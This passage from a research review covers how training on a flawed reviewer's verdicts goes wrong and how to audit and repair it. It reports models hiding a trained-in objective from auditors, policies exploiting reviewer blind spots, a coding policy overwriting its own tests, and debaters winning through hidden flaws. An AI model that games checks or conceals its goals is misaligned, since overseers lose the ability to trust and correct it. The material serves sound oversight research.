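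Before the final stage, an automated questioner could get the model to describe its objective. After that stage, the questioner almost never succeeded, even when it already knew the objective. Two tricks that had worked on Anthropic's original model, including asking it to write the user's next message, also failed. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, but they did not test whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

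AI agents can also play the game. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the original model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. To succeed, the agents needed tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results.

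*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including deference to users and invented citations. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time. With its best tool, which used a second model to write a wide range of prompts, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. The scoring was generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

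A policy that has learned from mistaken approvals is in some ways easier to audit than these models, because nobody has trained it to withstand questioning. But it may not represent its wrong answers as wrong, as may have been the case in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Asking it about its mistakes would then not reveal them, and auditors would have to check its outputs directly.

### A worked plan for one training run

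Suppose a developer trains a coding policy for 400 steps, with an AI judge approving or rejecting each program. The developer audits the policy five times, once before training and then after every 100 steps. The sizes and thresholds below are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Programs in each audit | Number | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, chosen at random | 300 | Pause if estimated accuracy is over 5 points below the best earlier audit, or if the 95% interval for J includes zero |
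| Rejected, chosen at random | 100 | Used with the approved sample to estimate accuracy and J |
| Approved, from each of three risky categories, such as file access | 60 each | Pause if 8 or more in a category are wrong |
| Containing planted errors | 60 | Do not rely on a clean result if the experts catch fewer than 48 |

Software shuffles all 640 programs and removes the judge's verdict, the reward, the training step and any sign of which programs contain planted errors. Experts can run the code and write their own tests. A second expert, also blinded, checks every reported error and a random tenth of the programs that the first expert passed. The judge also scores the programs with planted errors, to show which types of error it accepts, but these programs are not used in training.

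These invented results show how the thresholds might work. Before training, the judge approves 80% of programs, and the experts find errors in 15 of 300 approved programs and 70 of 100 rejected ones. Accuracy is therefore $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 82\%$, and J is 0.70. At step 300, the judge approves 90%, and the experts find errors in 45 of 300 approved programs and 60 of 100 rejected ones. Accuracy falls to 80.5%, and J falls to 0.26, with an interval from about 0.18 to 0.33.

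Neither overall threshold has been reached, because the fall in accuracy is well within the range of chance and J is still positive. But the run pauses if 20 of the 60 programs that handle file access are wrong, because a fault has become common in that category. The overall figures could stay acceptable for much longer if programs that handle file access are rare.

The threshold of eight is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. If 20% of the approved programs in a category are wrong, an audit has a 93% chance of reaching the threshold. If only 5% are wrong, the chance is about 1%. At that 5% rate, five audits of three categories have roughly a 14% chance of causing at least one unnecessary pause, which does far less harm than training on a growing fault. These figures assume that the experts catch every error. If they catch only 80%, faults will reach the threshold less often.

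After a pause, the auditors search stored outputs from earlier steps for the same fault. They sample widely spaced steps first, then look more closely at the period when it became common. Without the steps in between, they could misjudge when the fault began. An early version of the log-reading agent compared only the first and last steps of a run, and reported that the exploitation began at step 631 when it had begun at around step 116. Between audits, an agent can also search the logs for new patterns, and the experts can add any they confirm to the list of risky categories.

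Audits mainly require expert time. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one answer. At that speed, the first reviews would take about 530 hours per audit, or 2,700 hours for the run. A developer who can't spare that much time could examine 100 approved programs instead of 300, but finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

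## Which changes to training break the loop?

When a reviewer consistently misses an error, the changes to training that work best either bring in correct verdicts from outside the loop or fix the reviewer. Methods that only rescale the existing rewards or slow the policy's changes can help with random errors, but they still reward the error that the reviewer misses. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

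Moya and colleagues proved that no method using only the reviewer's verdicts can be guaranteed to solve the problem regardless of which outputs are actually correct. Suppose two developers train the same policy with the same reviewer, who approves programs with the "/safedir" check. On one developer's system, no other directory name starts that way, so the programs are correct. On the other's, one does, so they are wrong. The reviewer gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training records are identical. Any rule that uses only those records to make the programs rarer will do so for both developers, and one of them will lose correct answers. The proof assumes that the reviewer accepts every correct output. A developer who already suspects path checks can do better, but only by using information that the verdicts don't contain.

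### Trusted verdicts during training

The most direct remedy is to use an oracle, a source of correct verdicts, for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic verifiers. When they used the oracle every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued kept improving, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Runs that would have collapsed still collapsed slightly later, and preventing this required using the oracle every two steps.

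Each step used 256 outputs, so over 500 steps the oracle had to judge 12,800 outputs in the first case and 64,000 in the second. That is easy for arithmetic. But OpenAI's contractors needed 50 minutes per answer to review code, and at that rate 12,800 outputs would take more than 10,000 hours.

In most cases the policy also kept using the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier approved everything and the policy learned only from the oracle steps. An oracle should penalise the "/safedir" fault whenever it appears because, unlike a word such as "Certainly", it can't accompany a correct answer.

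Moya and colleagues propose using trusted verdicts more selectively. Auditors label some of the outputs the verifier accepted as correct or wrong, and each update gets an extra push towards the correct ones and away from the wrong ones. They prove that this push makes accepted errors rarer and correct outputs more common at the current policy, provided it is stronger than the verifier's pull towards the errors. In their language-model experiment, the method reversed a decline in correctness.

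### Labels and proofs for self-graded training

A policy that grades itself by majority vote needs outside help mainly on questions where the majority is wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems in a mathematics training set and used majority votes for others. These are average scores on six tests:

| Problems with correct answers supplied | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
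|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, targeted | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training still collapsed when labels were chosen at random but stayed stable when they were targeted. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by how far it would move the advantages, using the straight-line distance between the lists of advantages with and without the label. Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the distance is 5.7, because the right label reverses the sign of every advantage. If the other three are also wrong, the distance is 2.8, because the right label only cancels a bad update and leaves no solution to reward. Calculating this distance requires the correct answer, so a small classifier predicts it from features such as how the votes split and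 how long the solutions are.

Choosing the right problems to label explains only part of the gain. Discarding bad labels seems to matter at least as much as obtaining good ones. The targeted method also discarded problems whose majority answer looked unreliable, while the random method kept them. The random method did better when the researchers dropped all the unlabelled problems. When they chose which problems to label by the true distance but kept the majority votes for all the others, the 4B model reached only 35.0%.

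In mathematics, a formal proof can replace the bought label. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, translated each problem and its majority answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and rewarded the majority answer only if a program could prove it. They tried several rewards for the cases where the proof failed. These are averages over nine tests:

| Reward if the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
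|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer anyway | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Nothing | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| The more popular of the other answers, with a small penalty for the majority | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| *Comparison: correct answers supplied throughout* | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

The best version scored as well as training with the correct answers. However, the top row should match ordinary majority voting, since the majority answer earns the reward whether or not the proof succeeds. Ordinary majority voting scored 41.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, about seven points higher than the top row. Something other than the reward rule must have caused that gap, perhaps chance or a software detail, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

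The proof check also makes mistakes. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those an AI judge approved. Chen and colleagues trace the errors to the steps before the proof, such as the translation into Lean. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes. The method works only for problems that someone can state formally.

### Correcting for known error rates

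A developer who knows how often the reviewer errs can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel out on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. As before, let $a$ be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, $b$ the share of wrong ones, and $J = a - b$. Backward correction replaces the verdict $v$, which is 1 or 0, with

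$$\hat r = \frac{v-b}{J}$$

Forward correction instead gives each accepted output a weight of $1-a$ and each rejected one a weight of $-a$. Here are both for the earlier reviewer who accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones:

| | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted output | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Rejected output | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average for correct outputs | 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 |
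| Average for wrong outputs | 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5 |

Backward correction recovers the true rewards of 1 and 0. Forward correction moves the model in the right direction at half the strength, but it doesn't require the false positive rate, which is often hard to measure. Its updates also vary less when J is small. For a reviewer who accepts 55% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, backward correction turns the verdicts into +10 and −10, so each update is mostly noise.

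If errors are random and J is positive, training moves in the right direction without a correction. Backward correction mainly helps when there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. In the earlier example, the policy reached 81% accuracy with a reviewer whose J was 0.5, but would have reached 95% with a perfect reviewer. Backward correction would close that gap if the error rates were known exactly.

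Cai and colleagues also tested errors that were not fully random. Their verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct answers, depending on the format. A small Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected verdicts. It reached 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. GRPO's comparison within each group would cancel out corrections like these, so the researchers skipped that step and used the corrected values directly in the update. Some of the gain may come from that change.

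The gains are smaller with naturally occurring errors. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based answer checker and had a small AI judge recheck a sample of its rejections to estimate the false negative rate. Forward correction then added 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Sumyk and Kosovan improved their computer-use agents by 5.1 points with backward correction, but they had to set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the evaluator's errors.

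Neither correction can remove a blind spot, because both always give an accepted output a higher value than a rejected one. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer accepts 90% of correct outputs, 20% of obviously wrong ones and 95% of subtly wrong ones. After backward correction with the exact average rates, subtly wrong outputs still earn the most, with an average reward of 1.09, compared with 1.00 for correct outputs and −0.22 for obviously wrong ones.

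The same thing happens when the answer key contains the policy's own mistakes. On those questions the verifier accepts the policy's most common wrong answer and rejects the right one, and an adjustment based on average error rates can't reverse that. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with the true error rates on a dataset where half the reference answers were wrong, and it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. On their database task, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples. They did not test backward correction, but it has the same limitation.

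A correction can counter a blind spot if it targets a particular behaviour, as the penalty for agreeing with false beliefs does. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that detects a pattern in the policy's internal activity associated with shortcuts and lowers the advantage of outputs that show it. In a coding task where the policy could overwrite its own tests, this cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems the policy solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. However, the developers had to know what kind of shortcut to look for.

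### Repairing the reviewer

Repairing the reviewer stops it from rewarding a mistake, but someone has to find the mistake first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of an AI judge that approved answers containing certain meaningless strings. Researchers searched for these strings and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few disastrous runs had inflated the first average.

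A new search then found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The search was designed to find such strings, so a policy might take much longer to produce them, or never do so. Still, a developer can't treat one round of repair as final. The study also used only one pairing of policy and judge.

Faulty tests are easier to repair permanently. In Zhang's study of Python problems, fixing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that one project repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another project, stricter graders for AI agents cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success.

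A better check sometimes removes a class of mistakes. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier only checked that their answers gave the right labels, so they learned to list the labels one by one. A verifier that also required the answer to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle kept the training reward close to the true reward.

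Replacing a reviewer with a more accurate one has helped less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a popular rule-based checker but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Consulting a small AI judge whenever the rule-based checker rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. The judge can only add approvals, so it fixes false negatives but doesn't catch the errors the checker misses. The equivalent for human reviewers is AI critique, which carries the risk of over-reliance described earlier.

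### Limiting optimisation

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, either by stopping training early or by penalising the distance. Without such limits, as a policy trains against a reward model, the true reward eventually falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published scaling laws for this effect in 2022.

In the illustration with three kinds of output, stopping works fairly well. Accuracy is still within about two points of its peak after 60% more optimisation, so the timing needn't be exact. But subtle errors have already more than doubled by the time accuracy peaks, and stopping at that point doesn't reverse the increase.

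Developers also need a measure other than approval to know when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak judge, only a separate medical test, not the training reward, showed that the policy had begun to get worse. A developer with that test could have stopped training and kept the earlier, better version.

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why limits of this kind cannot correct a mistake. Penalties and clipping multiply an update by a number that is zero or positive, which can shrink a harmful update but never reverse it. Zhu and Kang's results fit this explanation. They tested several GRPO variants, including some that adapt the clipping or skip uninformative groups, on data with half the reference answers wrong. No variant improved on ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary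 GRPO trained on correct answers.

A penalty for diverging from the starting model also limits how much a policy can improve when its reviewer is imperfect but useful, as in the example where accuracy stopped at 81%. A strong penalty makes sense if the developer suspects that the reviewer has a serious blind spot, but it has little benefit if the reviewer's errors are random.

### Letting reviewers answer "cannot tell"

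A reviewer who must approve or reject every output will sometimes guess, and the guess counts in training like any other verdict. Developers could let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and withhold the reward in those cases. In a best-case test, Wang and colleagues used the true answers to identify and remove every wrong majority label, and training no longer collapsed.

How the developer withholds the reward affects what the policy learns. Suppose a reviewer approves four of eight programs, rejects two and cannot judge the other two. If the unjudged programs get a reward of 0, their advantage is −1, the same as for the rejected ones. The policy then learns to avoid programs that are hard to judge, including correct ones. If the developer leaves the unjudged programs out of the group, their advantage is 0, while the approved programs get +0.71 and the rejected ones get −1.41.

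Leaving out the outputs that reviewers cannot judge introduces a milder bias, because the policy then learns only from the rest. If reviewers can follow short programs but not long ones, the policy gets little direct training on long programs, and any improvement on them has to carry over from the short ones.

Hu and colleagues built an automated version with a third option. The system applies an update if the verifier's signals look reliable, sends borderline cases to a second verifier, and skips the rest. A borderline update goes ahead only if the second verifier agrees with the first. On grade-school mathematics problems, the system applied 41% of the proposed updates and needed 1.16 times as much verification as usual. About 7.0% of the applied updates pushed the model in the wrong direction, compared with 9.6% when the researchers chose the same number of updates at random. Most of the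 drop in harmful updates therefore came from making fewer updates.

They also calculate a statistical guarantee that the share of harmful updates stays below a chosen limit, here 8%. By their formula, guaranteeing this at 95% confidence for a system with exactly these rates would take more than 110,000 correctly labelled examples. The guarantee no longer holds once the policy's outputs or the verifier change, so the developer would need new labels as training went on.

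Abstention does little about errors a reviewer cannot detect, because the reviewer doesn't feel unsure about them. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left 43 solutions defective. Withholding the reward whenever participants rated their confidence below 4 out of 5 would have applied to only nine of those solutions.

### Making outputs easier to judge

Debate and task decomposition are meant to replace a hard judgement with easier ones. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue before a weaker judge, and one copy's role is to expose flaws in the other's answer. A reviewer who missed the "/safedir" fault could confirm it in seconds if the opposing copy pointed to "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". Task decomposition splits a question into parts small enough for the reviewer to check, then combines the results.

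Decomposition had mixed results in the two 2026 studies with people described earlier. It helped people with questions about long texts, but it also hid signs of deception and made people do worse on questions the AI got wrong. Neither study trained a policy on the resulting verdicts.

Those studies also suggest that letting people choose between competing answers is not enough by itself, since they often chose a wrong one. Each answer came with a reason, but nobody argued against the reasons. Debate would add those counterarguments.

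The main objection to debate is that a long argument can contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false, and a step picked at random has only a 1% chance of being the false one. To the judge, this looks just like an honest argument whose opponent can't find a flaw. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that debaters in OpenAI's early studies with people won this way, and also by using ambiguous language.

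Cross-examination is meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, so the debater can't change what a word meant once its original meaning becomes inconvenient. AISI points out that experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce this, since nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind, and that more recent human experiments have left cross-examination out.

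In 2025, researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to address the problem of hidden flaws. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second model estimates how likely each one is to be true, so the second model doesn't have to locate the false step. In theory, this avoids the problem under certain conditions, including that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

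A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but at 98% per step it has only a 13% chance. Few judges could tell these cases apart. An argument with several separate lines of support would be much more stable, so the reply may work for only some subjects. AISI lists prover-estimator debate as not yet tested in experiments and suggests trying it with human participants.

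### Matching the remedy to the error

The table lists the errors each remedy is best suited to and the errors it leaves in place. Many entries are based on one or two experiments with small models, and the entries for debate are based mostly on theory.

| Remedy | Errors it suits | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle on some training steps | Recurring false positives | Harmless-looking habits that accompany correct answers | Correct verdicts for 10–50% of outputs |
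| Targeted labels | Wrong majority votes in self-graded training | Wrong votes that the classifier takes for reliable ones | Correct answers for about 20% of problems |
| Proof check on the majority answer | Wrong majority votes in mathematics | Mistakes in translating the problem | A formal statement and proof attempt for each question |
| Correction for known error rates | Random errors, and some that depend on format | Blind spots, and answer keys with the policy's own mistakes | A labelled sample to measure the rates |
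| Retraining the judge or fixing the tests | Blind spots that someone has found | Blind spots that nobody has found | Repeated searches |
| Early stopping and penalties | Blind spots that grow slowly | Mistakes already learned | Lost progress when the reviewer is useful |
| "Cannot tell" verdicts | Errors on outputs the reviewer finds doubtful | Confident mistakes | Less training on outputs that are hard to judge |
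| Debate and decomposition | Errors a reviewer can confirm once someone points them out | Flaws that no participant can locate | More work for each verdict |
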